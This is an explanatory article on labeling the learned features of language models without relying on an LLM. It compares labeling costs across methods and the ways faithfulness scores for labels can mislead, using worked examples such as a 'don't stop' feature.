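# Labeling learned features without a language model: methods, errors and use in safety audits

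## What a feature label is and what makes one cheap

A feature label is a short, human-readable description of what makes one signal inside a neural network rise or how that signal affects the network's output. It can be a few keywords, a list of tokens, a pattern or a full sentence. Researchers in interpretability, the study of how trained networks arrive at their answers, need labels in bulk because their tools split one model into thousands or millions of signals, each initially identified only by an index number. Today, most labels are sentences that a large language model (LLM) writes after reading some examples. Simpler procedures, from counting words to multiplying two matrices, can also produce labels. How much a reader loses by using them depends on what the label is supposed to describe.

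### Neurons, features and sparse autoencoders

An LLM processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At every layer, the model computes a vector of numbers, called activations, for each token. A running vector called the residual stream carries results from one layer to the next. Each layer contains a feed-forward block, and a neuron is one coordinate of that block's intermediate vector. In their survey *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions*, Feldhus and Kopf (2025) count a neuron as firing when its activation is positive.

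Labeling individual neurons mostly fails because many of them are polysemantic, meaning they fire on several unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. The usual explanation is superposition, in which the model represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own combination of neurons. This works tolerably as long as few features are active at once.

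A neuron can come to respond to more than one situation even without superposition. Bricken and colleagues give a toy case with a single on/off neuron and four equally common situations, A to D, each with its own correct next token. If the neuron fires only on A, the model predicts the right token for A and splits its probability evenly among three tokens the rest of the time, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, about 0.82. If the neuron fires on both A and B, the model always splits its probability evenly between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, about 0.69. Training lowers the loss, so here it favors the neuron that fires on both.

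A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate small network that learns to rewrite activations in cleaner units. In the notation of Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *SAEVerbalizer*, it computes

$$\mathbf{z} = f(W_{\text{enc}}\mathbf{h} + \mathbf{b}_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{\mathbf{h}} = W_{\text{dec}}\mathbf{z} + \mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}}.$$

The activation vector $\mathbf{h}$ has $d$ entries, and $\mathbf{z}$ has $m$ entries, with $m$ usually much larger than $d$. The function $f$ is often ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Training pushes $\hat{\mathbf{h}}$ toward $\mathbf{h}$ and penalizes large or numerous entries in $\mathbf{z}$, so most entries of $\mathbf{z}$ are zero on any one token. Bricken and colleagues trained their autoencoders on 8 billion activation vectors from a layer with 512 neurons. Their main run produced 4,096 features, and their largest dictionary had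 131,072.

Each entry $z_i$ is the activation of one feature, which has two vectors. The first is row $i$ of $W_{\text{enc}}$, whose dot product with $\mathbf{h}$, plus a bias, determines whether the feature fires and how strongly. The second is column $i$ of $W_{\text{dec}}$. Whenever the feature fires, the SAE adds $z_i$ times this column to the reconstruction. In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, Liu and Deng (2026) treat a feature as the pair of vectors, because either can be interpretable without the other. (They write vectors as rows, so their "encoder column" is the encoder row here, and their "decoder row" is the decoder column.) To switch a feature off in the model, researchers subtract $z_i$ times its decoder column from the residual stream and observe what changes.

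A transcoder is similar to an SAE, but it learns to predict a layer's output from its input through a sparse set of features, so it imitates the layer's computation, while an SAE only re-describes a state. Its features need labels too. *How a failed experiment broke and fixed my view on feature*, a forum post about labeling, uses the example of a model completing "the capital of the state containing Dallas is". A cross-layer transcoder, which spans several layers, turns that computation into a graph of active features, and the graph makes little sense until somebody works out that one node stands for "Dallas" and another for "say a capital".

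### A label is a claim that can fail

The label "Dallas" describes the text that makes its feature fire, while "Say a capital" describes what the model will produce next. Both are predictions that someone with access to the model can check.

EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, treats a label as a classifier that should predict whether the feature is active in a given text. Its example is a feature that fires on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". The label "the word *stop*" has full recall because it covers every place where the feature fires, but poor precision because it also predicts firing at every other "stop". The label "*stop* after *don't*" is precise but misses the half of the pattern that involves "won't". Both labels would look fine to someone who glanced at a few top examples, particularly if those examples all contained "don't".

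The problem can be worse on the output side. One feature that EleutherAI examined in the small model Pythia fires on function words and punctuation marks with nothing obvious in common, but its writing vector makes the model more likely to output "her", "she" and "herself". A label based only on the activating texts would be nearly uninformative, while "promotes female pronouns" is short and testable. A label should therefore make clear which side it describes, since readers can infer little about one side from a claim about the other.

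*When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) repeats earlier advice to treat automated interpretations only as hypotheses about what a feature might correspond to. The same advice applies to any label, whoever or whatever produced it, including a bare list of keywords.

### The standard pipeline

LLM-written labels go back to *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023), in which Bills, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI labeled neurons in GPT-2. *Automated Interpretability* (Atkinson and Feucht, 2024) describes the three roles in the method: the subject model being studied, an explainer that writes the label, and a simulator that uses the label to predict activations. In the OpenAI work, the subject was the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2, and GPT-4 was both explainer and simulator.

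Later versions keep the same three steps. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) gives a well-documented version for SAEs.

1. *Collect activating texts.* They ran the subject model over 10 million tokens of web text and recorded where each feature fired. On this sample about 15% of the features in a large SAE for Gemma 2 9B never fired at all, which leaves nothing to label them from. With text closer to the SAE's training data, that share fell to 1%.
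2. *Have a model write a sentence.* The explainer, Llama 3.1 70B, saw 40 excerpts of 32 tokens each, with the firing tokens marked and their strengths listed. For a feature that fires in phrases like "will return to", "circle back" and "forced to retreat", it wrote a label about words of movement or change, often a return.
3. *Score the sentence.* Another LLM call receives the label and a mix of texts, and tries to tell which of them activate the feature.

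*Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) still describes the typical pipeline as sampling a few documents from across a feature's activation range and asking an LLM to describe the feature in about 10 to 20 tokens.

### Three places where an LLM can enter

Labeling a feature involves choosing the evidence, wording the label and scoring it. In the standard pipeline, an LLM words and scores the label, while the evidence comes from sorting or sampling recorded activations. Methods advertised as LLM-free tend to remove the LLM from one of these jobs and leave it in another, which matters a good deal to anyone avoiding LLMs out of distrust.

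*Automated Feature Labeling with Token-Space Gradient Descent* (Schulz and Fallows, 2025) describes a method that finds a label by gradient descent rather than having an LLM propose one. An optimizer adjusts a candidate token until a language model, given that token, predicts the feature's activations well. Every step of the search therefore still depends on an LLM to determine what a word covers.

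Liu and Deng multiply a feature's reading and writing vectors by the model's token matrices and list the highest-scoring tokens, which requires no corpus or explainer. They use an LLM only afterwards, to check that their filter for coherent token lists works, and a user could skip that check. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) instead takes its labels from an annotated dataset. It marks a text as positive for a feature when the feature fires on a large enough share of the text's tokens, compares these marks with the dataset's labels, and keeps the best-matching pairs of feature and label. No LLM writes or scores anything in this method, but it can only assign labels that the dataset already contains.

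SAEVerbalizer labels new features without activating texts. Meng and colleagues fine-tuned an LLM to put features' writing vectors into words, and they insert a new feature's vector into that LLM to get its label. Labeling each feature takes little work, but the method depends heavily on LLMs, since an LLM writes the labels and an LLM judge scores them. The training labels came from Neuronpedia, a public feature database whose explanations are based on top-activating examples.

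Some recent work uses LLMs for steps that previously did not involve them. In *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026), an agent writes twelve prompts that should activate the feature under the current hypothesis and twelve matched controls that should not. It then revises the hypothesis based on the results. Four of its seven scores also come from an LLM.

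When one kind of system fills several of these roles, the cause of a bad score is hard to identify. The feature may have no clear meaning, the explainer may have missed its meaning, or the scorer may have misread a good label. In *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations*, Paulo and Belrose (2026) respond to this problem by evaluating SAEs without written labels.

### What a label costs

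Without automation, a person has to write each label, which is slow. In *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description* (2024), Choi, Huang and colleagues at the research lab Transluce had an expert label 100 neurons of Llama 3.1 8B, at about 3.6 minutes each. At that pace, labeling all 458,752 of the model's neurons would take about 27,500 hours, or nearly fourteen working years.

Labeling with an LLM is far cheaper. In July 2024 EleutherAI estimated that its pipeline could interpret 1.5 million GPT-2 features for $1,300 with Llama 3.1 or $8,500 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, compared with about $200,000 for earlier methods. The costs per feature below are these and later totals divided by the number of features.

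| Estimate | Work | Model | Dollars per feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| EleutherAI, July 2024 | Earlier methods | – | 0.13 |
| EleutherAI, July 2024 | Whole pipeline | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.0057 |
| EleutherAI, July 2024 | Whole pipeline | Llama 3.1 | 0.0009 |
| Paulo and colleagues, October 2024 | Writing one label | Llama 3.1 70B | 0.0002 |
| Paulo and colleagues, October 2024 | Scoring it on 100 texts | Llama 70B | 0.006–0.007 |
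| Paulo and colleagues, October 2024 | Scoring it by token-by-token simulation | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2.19 |
| Choi and colleagues, October 2024 | 25 drafts for each direction of a neuron, with scores | GPT-4o mini, plus a local scorer | 0.046 |
| Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, May 2026 | Writing one label | GPT-4o mini | 0.0002 |
| Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, May 2026 | Agent, 13 calls | GPT-4o mini | 0.0061 |
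| Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, May 2026 | Agent, 13 calls (projected) | GPT-5.4 | 0.124 |

A one-sentence label from a small model cost about $0.0002 in both 2024 and May 2026. At that rate, labeling an SAE with 262,000 features, the width Meng and colleagues used, costs about $52. The same call to GPT-5.4 would cost roughly a cent at the list prices Marin-Llobet and Ferrando give, or $2,600 for the whole SAE. Their projection for the full agent on GPT-5.4 is probably too low, because the same formula gives $0.002 for GPT-4o mini, where they measured $0.0061.

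Most of the cost of labeling comes from repetition and checking. Transluce's figure is higher than the others because it covers fifty drafts per neuron, with 25 candidates each for positive and negative activations. Each draft costs about $0.0007 to write. In the figures of Paulo and colleagues, scoring a label on 100 texts costs around thirty times as much as writing it. The gap is narrower in tokens, with 1,280 tokens of examples for the explainer and 17,000 to 20,000 tokens for the scorer. A method that replaces the explainer but keeps an LLM scorer therefore saves the smaller part of the cost.

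These prices also exclude the cost of finding the examples. Transluce's breakdown covers writing and scoring, but not the cost of running an 8-billion-parameter model over a corpus of more than ten billion tokens.

### Why anyone still wants labels without an LLM

Speed is a better reason than money to avoid generating a sentence for each feature if a sentence costs a fiftieth of a cent. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando measured 7.4 seconds for a one-shot label, so 262,000 features would take about 22 days one at a time, and their agent, at 176 seconds each, would need almost a year and a half. Parallel calls shorten this a lot. Meng and colleagues object more to having to run the model over the corpus again for every new SAE, compute activations and retrieve examples before any explainer can start. Keyword lists drawn from activating texts require the same work. Only labels that come from the weights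 avoid it, and *Enhancing Automated Interpretability* (2025) reports that a token list read from a feature's output direction is sometimes nearly as good at describing its inputs, enough to serve as a "cheap replacement".

Reproducibility matters more to anyone who has to defend a finding later. Feldhus and Kopf note that LLM-written descriptions change with the prompt and the choice of model. In *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2026) saw a similar problem in a related task, when they asked an LLM to find planted correlations in a collection of texts. Whether it found them depended on the order of the texts, even at temperature 0, the setting meant to remove randomness from its output. A token count over the same data gives the same list every time, though that list can be wrong.

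Labeling raises privacy concerns because the evidence is raw text. Choi and colleagues took some of theirs from a public collection of a million chatbot conversations and sent excerpts to a commercial model. A hospital that did this with its own records would be giving them to an outside company. This is a stronger reason to run the labeler in-house than to abandon LLMs, since Choi and colleagues also trained an 8-billion-parameter explainer that anyone could run locally, and it outscored their fine-tuned GPT-4o mini. Simpler labels can also compromise privacy, since a list of top-activating examples exposes the records to everyone who reads it.

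The objection in principle to LLM-written labels is that they explain one opaque model with another. Liu and Deng argue that faithful interpretability needs methods that are not themselves opaque. Feldhus and Kopf make the narrower point that a description's high score may reflect the simulator's skill at matching patterns as much as the description's quality. A token list adds no opaque step, but it leaves part of the interpretation to the reader, who has to decide what "her, she, herself" means.

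Some people working on alternatives don't expect them to last. In a forum post also titled *Automated Feature Labeling with Token-Space Gradient Descent*, that method's developers write that they aren't keen to extend it, partly because LLMs keep getting better at tasks with checkable answers, such as finding a good label. The forum post on the Dallas graph proposes counting tokens where a feature's examples closely resemble one another, paying for a frontier LLM where the pattern only shows across the wider context, and sending the rest to a person. Its author has not yet tried this on a real graph.

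## How to score whether a label is faithful

A label predicts where a feature fires, so anyone who has recorded the feature's activations can score the label as a classifier. Let $A$ be the set of places where the feature fires and $L$ the set of places where the label predicts firing. Then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{|A \cap L|}{|L|}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{|A \cap L|}{|A|}, \qquad F_1 = \frac{2 \cdot \text{precision} \cdot \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}.$$

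$F_1$ stays close to the lower of precision and recall, so perfect recall can't make up for poor precision. The scores depend on whether a "place" is a single token or a short text.

All three measures ignore how strongly the feature fires. Paulo and colleagues argue that this matters little for SAE features, which are inactive on nearly all tokens, so most of their variance comes from whether they fire at all. The measures are less informative for features that fire almost everywhere. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) note in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* that such features are trivial to explain with token patterns.

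Measuring the precision of a written label takes a lot of compute, because an LLM would have to read a large corpus once for every label. The usual tests therefore use a small sample, and how that sample is chosen accounts for many of the kinds of error they miss.

### The "don't stop" feature

The earlier example of a "stop" feature comes from Bills and colleagues, who found one that fires at the end of "don't stop" or "can't stop". Gao and colleagues point out that a label covering every "stop" still got a high score.

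Suppose "stop" occurs 1,000 times in a text, and the feature fires only on the 100 occurrences that follow "don't" or "can't". The label "stop" covers those 100 tokens and 900 others, so it has a recall of 1.0, a precision of 0.10 and an $F_1$ of 0.18.

A balanced test might use 100 tokens on which the feature fires and 100 random tokens on which it doesn't. Only 900 of the 999,900 tokens on which it doesn't fire are "stop", so a random 100 include 0.09 of them on average, and the label is correct on almost every item.

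The table compares it with two other labels, assuming that 60 of the 100 firings follow "don't". In the last column, the negatives are all occurrences of "stop" on which the feature does not fire. Negatives that resemble the activating texts, as these do, are called hard negatives.

| Label | Precision | Recall | $F_1$ | Accuracy, random negatives | Accuracy, hard negatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
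| "stop" | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.9995 | 0.50 |
| "stop" after "don't" | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| "stop" after "don't" or "can't" | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

With random negatives, the broad label scores twenty points higher than the narrow one, although its $F_1$ is far lower. Using longer texts as negatives hardly helps. If each has 32 tokens, about three in 100 will contain "stop", and the broad label will still score 98.6%. Gao and colleagues expect this failure to get worse as SAEs grow, because the features become sparser and more specific.

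### Simulating the activations

In the original test by Bills and colleagues, a simulator LLM reads the label and a text and predicts an activation $\hat a_t$ for every token. The score is the Pearson correlation with the true activations $a_t$, pooled over all tokens in the test set:

$$r = \frac{\sum_t (a_t - \bar a)(\hat a_t - \bar{\hat a})}{\sqrt{\sum_t (a_t - \bar a)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_t (\hat a_t - \bar{\hat a})^2}}.$$

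This formula does not favor broad labels. If the feature is rare and both series are 0 or 1, $r$ over a whole corpus is close to $\sqrt{\text{precision} \times \text{recall}}$. That gives 0.32 for "stop" and 0.77 for "stop" after "don't", so the narrower label correctly scores higher.

The test set causes this problem because it normally mixes the texts that activate the feature most with a few random ones. A few hundred random tokens will usually contain no "stop", so the broad label scores as well as the correct one. EleutherAI describes this as a bias toward recall. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) reports that scores fell significantly when labels were rescored on random fragments alone, though SAE features still beat the baselines. But most features are active in less than 0.1% of the data, so a small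 random sample may contain no activations to predict.

Mixing top and random texts also lets a simulator score well without locating the right token. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, splits the correlation into two parts:

$$r = \sqrt{(1-B)(1-\hat B)}\;r_{\text{within}} + \sqrt{B\hat B}\;r_{\text{between}}.$$

Here $B$ is the share of the variance in true activations that lies between texts, and $\hat B$ is the same share for the predictions. The correlation $r_{\text{between}}$ compares the texts' average activations, while $r_{\text{within}}$ compares how tokens deviate from their own text's average. A simulator that can identify the right kind of text, but not which tokens matter, can still raise its score through the $r_{\text{between}}$ term.

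Chen tested this on 400 neurons from OpenAI's release for GPT-2 XL, where GPT-4's simulations had an average correlation of 0.160. Predicting 1 on every token of the five top texts and 0 elsewhere gave 0.227 without any label. The comparison isn't fair, because GPT-4 did not know which texts those were. Still, it shows that a correlation of 0.2 on such data is weak evidence that a label is faithful, and Chen recommends reporting the within-text part separately.

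### Detection and fuzzing

Paulo and colleagues replaced the token-by-token predictions with yes/no questions. In detection, an LLM reads the label and a text and decides whether the feature fires anywhere in it. In fuzzing, the text comes with some tokens marked, and the LLM decides whether those tokens fit the label. The usual score for both is balanced accuracy:

$$\text{BA} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\text{share of positives accepted} + \text{share of negatives rejected}\right).$$

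Random guessing scores 0.5 on average. Paulo and colleagues used 100 activating and 100 non-activating texts per feature. Smaller versions remain common. For example, *Sparse Transformer* (2026) reports the mean accuracy on ten examples that activate each neuron and ten that don't.

The problem with random negatives affects both tests. A label can also get full marks on detection if it identifies the right kind of text but the wrong token, and it can score well on fuzzing if it names the right tokens but leaves out the context. Running both tests exposes these errors. For example, one Gemma 2 feature fires on verbs in phrases like "This is needed because". Its label, about verbs that link a subject to additional information, scored 0.90 on fuzzing but only 0.43 on detection, because linking verbs also occur in many kinds of sentences where the feature doesn't fire.

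Fuzzing scores also depend on how the code places marks. Chen reconstructed the items behind 1,001 fuzzing runs that Neuronpedia stores for GPT-2 small. The negatives had 3.6 marks on average, compared with 1.9 for the activating texts. A rule based only on the negatives' mark count reached a balanced accuracy of 0.969, compared with 0.838 for the LLM scorers that read the labels.

When Chen evened out the marks, Llama 3.1 70B's score changed by only 0.001, so the model had not been relying on them. Chen found no evidence that published rankings of features or SAEs are wrong. The absolute scores are harder to trust because a rule that ignores the label can match them.

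### Similarity and likelihood

Embedding scoring treats the label as a search query. A small encoder turns the label and each test text into vectors, and their cosine similarity measures how well the text matches the label. The score is the AUROC, the probability that a random activating text matches the label better than a random non-activating one. With the 400-million-parameter encoder that Paulo and colleagues used, scoring 100,000 features costs about $50, less than a tenth of what detection costs.

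The encoder's embeddings mostly reflect the general subject of a text, and only slightly the token on which the feature fires. For example, the label for a feature that fires on "plus" described logical operators and conjunctions. It scored 0.73 on simulation but only 0.43 on embedding similarity, which is worse than chance, because sentences containing "plus" can be about anything.

Surprisal scoring uses a language model without asking it any questions. It measures how much the label $z$ helps the model predict a text $x$, compared with a dummy label $\tilde z$ such as "Various unrelated sentences":

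$$\log p(x \mid z) - \log p(x \mid \tilde z).$$

This gain should be larger on activating texts, and the score is again an AUROC. When Paulo and colleagues compared the tests with human ratings of 81 labels, the rank correlation was 0.69 for fuzzing, 0.60 for simulation, 0.59 for detection, 0.34 for surprisal and 0.32 for embedding. Surprisal and embedding are useful for finding very bad labels quickly, but they are a poor basis for choosing between two decent ones.

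### Generating new texts from the label

A test can also start from the label and work toward the feature. *SAEExplainer* (2026) has an LLM write five texts that should activate the feature according to its label and five neutral ones. The subject model then reads them, and the strongest activation in each text counts as that text's activation. If these values are $M_1$ to $M_5$ for the activating texts, the set's average is

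$$\bar M = \frac{M_1 + M_2 + M_3 + M_4 + M_5}{5}.$$

A faithful label should produce a much higher average on these texts than on the neutral ones.

Generation tests precision more directly than random negatives do. An LLM given the label "stop" may well write "stop the car", which won't activate the feature. Generation is weaker at testing recall, because the LLM may not write every kind of text that activates the feature. In EleutherAI's example, if the generator always writes "don't stop", the test never shows that the feature also activates after "won't". When EleutherAI had an LLM write ten texts for each of 300 GPT-2 labels, a significant fraction of the labels failed to produce activating texts. Either the labels left out essential context or the generator didn't follow them closely enough, and the test alone can't show which.

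### Testing what the feature does to the output

All the tests so far concern what makes a feature fire. Bills and colleagues point out that a neuron that fires on periods might make the model capitalize the next word or add one to a sentence counter. The label "periods" would get the same score in both cases. To tell these cases apart, a researcher has to change the activation and observe the output.

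In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) score a label by swapping a neuron's activations between inputs. If a neuron is labeled as representing years, they replace its activation on one input with its activation on another and check whether the model's behavior changes as it should if the label is right. The score is the share of swaps that succeed. They applied their framework to OpenAI's labels for GPT-2 XL neurons and called the findings "inauspicious".

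Paulo and colleagues measure whether text generated under an intervention makes the label easier to guess:

$$S = \mathbb{E}\left[\log p(z \mid \text{text with the intervention})\right] - \mathbb{E}\left[\log p(z \mid \text{text without it})\right].$$

The probability comes from a scorer LLM. An extreme intervention can force the model to repeat one word, which makes the effect easy to describe, so features are compared only at equal strength. Strength here is the average KL divergence, which measures how far the intervention shifts the model's next-token probabilities. Fuzzing and intervention scores had a slight negative correlation across features, so a good score on inputs (fuzzing) is no reason to expect a good score on outputs (intervention).

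A more demanding test would replace a feature's true activations with activations predicted from its label and check whether the model still works. Paulo and Belrose report that they tried this earlier, with mostly negative results.

### FADE's four measures

*FADE* (Puri, Jain and colleagues, 2025) combines several of these ideas and reports the results separately. An LLM, usually GPT-4o mini, writes the test texts and rates how strongly a text expresses the concept in the label.

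*Clarity* is a generation test. The LLM writes texts from the label, and the score measures how well the feature's activations separate them from random natural texts. Puri and colleagues avoid asking for texts *without* the concept, which they compare to asking someone not to think about pink elephants. They use the absolute Gini coefficient,

$$G = |2 \cdot \text{AUROC} - 1|,$$

which is 0 when the two sets of activations overlap completely and 1 when they separate perfectly.

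*Responsiveness* applies the same formula to natural texts, chosen from the feature's highest activations and from lower levels. The LLM rates each text 0, 1 or 2 for the concept, and texts rated 1 are excluded as unclear.

*Purity* uses the same ratings to check whether strong activations are exclusive to the concept. It is the average precision,

$$\text{AP} = \sum_j (r_j - r_{j-1})\,p_j,$$

where $p_j$ and $r_j$ are the precision and recall at each activation threshold. The roles are reversed here, with the feature as the classifier and the LLM's rating as the truth. The share of activating texts that fit the label, which FADE counts as precision, is therefore the *label's* recall in the terms used above.

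*Faithfulness* is a steering test. The subject model continues random texts while Puri and colleagues multiply the feature's activation by a range of factors. If $R_0$ is the share of continuations that express the concept with the feature at zero, and $R_{\max}$ is the highest share at any factor, the score is

$$\frac{\max(R_{\max} - R_0,\,0)}{1 - R_0}.$$

For instance, raising the share from 10% to 25% gives a score of 0.17. The formula can't detect a feature that suppresses a concept, and the procedure doesn't check whether the steered text still makes sense.

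One of their examples closely resembles the "stop" case. A feature fires on "under someone's belt", but its label is just "belt". Responsiveness and purity are high because the strongly activating texts contain the word "belt". Clarity is low because LLM-written texts about belts don't activate the feature.

A label with a good simulation score can still have these problems. Puri and colleagues examined the 10% of Choi and colleagues' Llama 3.1 labels that had the highest simulation scores. These labels were only marginally better than average on clarity and responsiveness, and they were worse on purity.

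In Gemma 2 2B, labels for SAE features had a lower mean clarity than labels for ordinary neurons (0.57 against 0.67), but SAE features scored higher on purity (0.69 against 0.61). Widening the SAE from 16,000 to 65,000 features lowered the clarity of Neuronpedia's labels from 0.43 to 0.29. Puri and colleagues suspect that wider SAEs split concepts so finely that the explainer misses the distinctions.

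They also scored labels from two methods that take little compute. TF-IDF picks words that are frequent in the activating texts and rare elsewhere, and the unembedding method lists the tokens that the feature's output direction promotes. MaxAct* is their own LLM pipeline.

| Label source | Clarity | Responsiveness | Purity | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuronpedia (LLM-written) | 0.43 | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.21 |
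| TF-IDF keywords | 0.42 | 0.72 | 0.53 | 0.21 |
| Unembedding tokens | 0.38 | 0.65 | 0.61 | 0.29 |
| MaxAct* (LLM-written) | 0.57 | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.21 |

The better LLM pipeline scores highest on the three input measures, and the token list scores highest on the output measure. Neuronpedia's sentences do not score clearly higher than a keyword list. Averaging the four columns would hide these results.

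### Better negatives and weaker activations

The most direct way to fix the "stop" problem is to include texts that nearly fit the label. *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations* (Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi, 2025) uses negative sentences that resemble the activating ones, which falsify overly broad labels more effectively. EleutherAI looks for counterexamples in texts that activate a *neighboring* feature, meaning one whose decoder vector points in a similar direction. This method is complicated by the fact that two neighbors may fire on the same text. *Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Reasoning Features in Language Models* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2026) inserts tokens to test whether they alone trigger a supposed reasoning feature, and uses an LLM to help search for counterexamples.

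Accuracy on hard negatives isn't precision either, because the test says nothing about how common the lookalikes are. Suppose a corpus has $h$ lookalikes for every place where the feature fires, and the label wrongly accepts a share $f$ of them. Ignoring other errors,

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{recall}}{\text{recall} + f h}.$$

For the label "stop", $h = 9$ and $f = 1$, which gives 0.10 again. If there were one lookalike for every hundred firings, the label would have a precision of 0.99 and be usable.

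Positive examples also need to be chosen carefully, because if they all come from the strongest activations, a label can pass while missing most of what the feature does. Paulo and colleagues take ten texts from each tenth of the activation range. For one feature, a label based only on the top examples described buffers that separate or protect things. A label based on examples from the whole range also covered "buff" and "Buffy", and it scored 0.93 on detection, compared with 0.74 for the narrower label.

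### When the feature is at fault

Some features can't have a label that is both short and precise, because they fire on only an arbitrary part of what they seem to represent. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, test for this without writing a label. They show an LLM 15 excerpts that activate the feature and have it write ten new texts of the same kind. The feature's sensitivity is the share of these texts that activate it. A label that described the excerpts perfectly would have roughly this precision on such texts.

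In a Gemma 2 2B SAE with about a million features, most of the features tested did well. However, of the 1,347 with an automated interpretability score of at least 0.9, 82 fired on half or fewer of the new texts, including 23 that fired on a fifth or fewer. Poor imitation doesn't seem to explain these failures, since human raters judged 79% of the texts that failed to activate the feature indistinguishable from the original excerpts, compared with 83% for real activating texts.

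The figure of 82 probably makes the SAE look better than it is, because Tian and colleagues left out rare features and features that stopped firing on shortened excerpts, which removed 79% of the features in SAEs of this size. They also found that average sensitivity falls as SAEs get wider. One known cause is feature absorption, in which a "math" feature does not fire on algebra because a more specific "algebra" feature fires instead. If a feature that appears to detect harmful requests has low sensitivity, it misses many of them even though every example on the dashboard looks right.

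Paulo and Belrose also score features without labels, but they measure how coherent the activating texts look. In their intruder test, a person or an LLM sees five texts and has to find the one that doesn't activate the feature. The other four activate it at a similar strength. Guessing would succeed 20% of the time. On 56 features from SAEs for a small model, people succeeded 65% of the time, and 78% when the four texts came from the strongest activations. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's scores had a rank correlation of 0.85 with the human scores.

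Their cheaper version replaces the judge with an encoder of 22 million parameters. For a text vector $q$, it computes

$$\Delta(q) = \text{mean cosine}(q, E^+) - \text{mean cosine}(q, E^-),$$

where $E^+$ holds the vectors of activating texts and $E^-$ those of non-activating ones. A coherent feature should give its own texts a higher $\Delta$. In practice the AUROC was close to 0.5 except for the strongest activations, where it reached 0.64 to 0.70, and the correlation with human intruder scores was only 0.48. As with labels, the encoder mostly missed which token was active.

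### Sanity checks on the scores

A faithfulness score should fall when the label gets worse. The simplest check is to give each feature another feature's label and see whether the score falls. Paulo and colleagues found a median score of 0.51 for random labels on both fuzzing and detection, against about 0.75 for real ones. Chen applied the same check to a commercial decision model that predicts activations. On natural text cut at random positions, the model's average correlation was 0.331 when it was given the real labels and 0.013 when it was given shuffled ones, so its predictions clearly depended on the labels.

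Beating a random label is a weak test, though. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen et al., 2025) uses subtler changes. Its Missing Labels Test removes some of the places where the concept is marked as occurring, and its Extra Labels Test adds wrong ones. Many common measures fail, including recall alone, AUROC, the difference in mean activation, and any measure that uses top-and-random sampling.

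In the "stop" example, the label "stop" is too broad, yet as a predictor of firing it has an AUROC of 0.9995 even over the entire corpus, because its 900 false alarms are a tiny fraction of the 999,900 silent tokens. The difference in mean activation fails to penalize a label that is too narrow. It is about the same for "stop" after "don't" as for the complete label, since the feature fires on everything that either label covers.

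Other checks test whether a good score is evidence that the model has learned anything. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on Pythia models from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of those models with randomized weights. Although the randomized copies had learned nothing, in many settings their features got fuzzing scores similar to those of the trained models. The scores differed more in the smallest models. As a control, they replaced each token's embedding in a trained model with fresh random noise, and the scores dropped to near chance, which showed that fuzzing can give low scores.

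The likely reason is that a random network still represents different words differently. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activation spreads across tokens. Features in the randomized models tended to fire on one or a few specific tokens at every depth, while those in the trained models became less tied to single tokens in later layers. A label like "the word *watermelon*" can therefore be faithful to a feature of a network that can't perform any task. This weakens the scores as evidence that an SAE has uncovered learned computation, but matters less when the only question is whether a label fits.

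Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) report a related result in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, where SAEs with random feature directions scored close to fully trained ones. Small differences in score also deserve some suspicion, because the same SAE's scores can vary noticeably with the random seed. Chanin found this in an audit of the standard suite SAEBench, *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*

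### Scoring a keyword or token list without an LLM

A list of tokens can be used directly as a rule that predicts the feature will fire on every token in the list and nowhere else. A computer can apply this rule to millions of recorded activations and measure precision and recall at the feature's natural firing rate, without anyone having to choose negative examples. Token lists can therefore be tested more strictly than LLM-written labels usually are.

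Gao and colleagues scored short token patterns with wildcards, produced by an improved version of Neuron to Graph, because measuring precision with GPT-4 was too expensive. One feature's pattern had a precision of 0.97 and a recall of 0.56, while another's clearly failed, with a precision of 0.06 and a recall of 0.05.

EleutherAI has a quick test for labels that name a single token. It puts the token among 19 random ones and checks whether the feature still fires. The "stop" feature would not fire on most of these sequences, which would show that its label omits the context the feature depends on.

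| Test | Version for a keyword or token list | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Precision, recall, $F_1$ | Match the list against every recorded token | Words that a reader would infer from the list |
| Simulation, fuzzing | Predict 1 on listed tokens and 0 elsewhere | The same, plus whatever the sample leaves out |
| Detection | Predict firing when a text contains a listed word | Which token fires |
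| Embedding similarity | Compare the list with each text using a small encoder | Which token fires |
| Generation | Scrambled sentences, or corpus sentences with a listed word | Firing on words outside the list |
| Output test | Raise or remove the feature and measure the listed tokens' probabilities | The same idea in other words |

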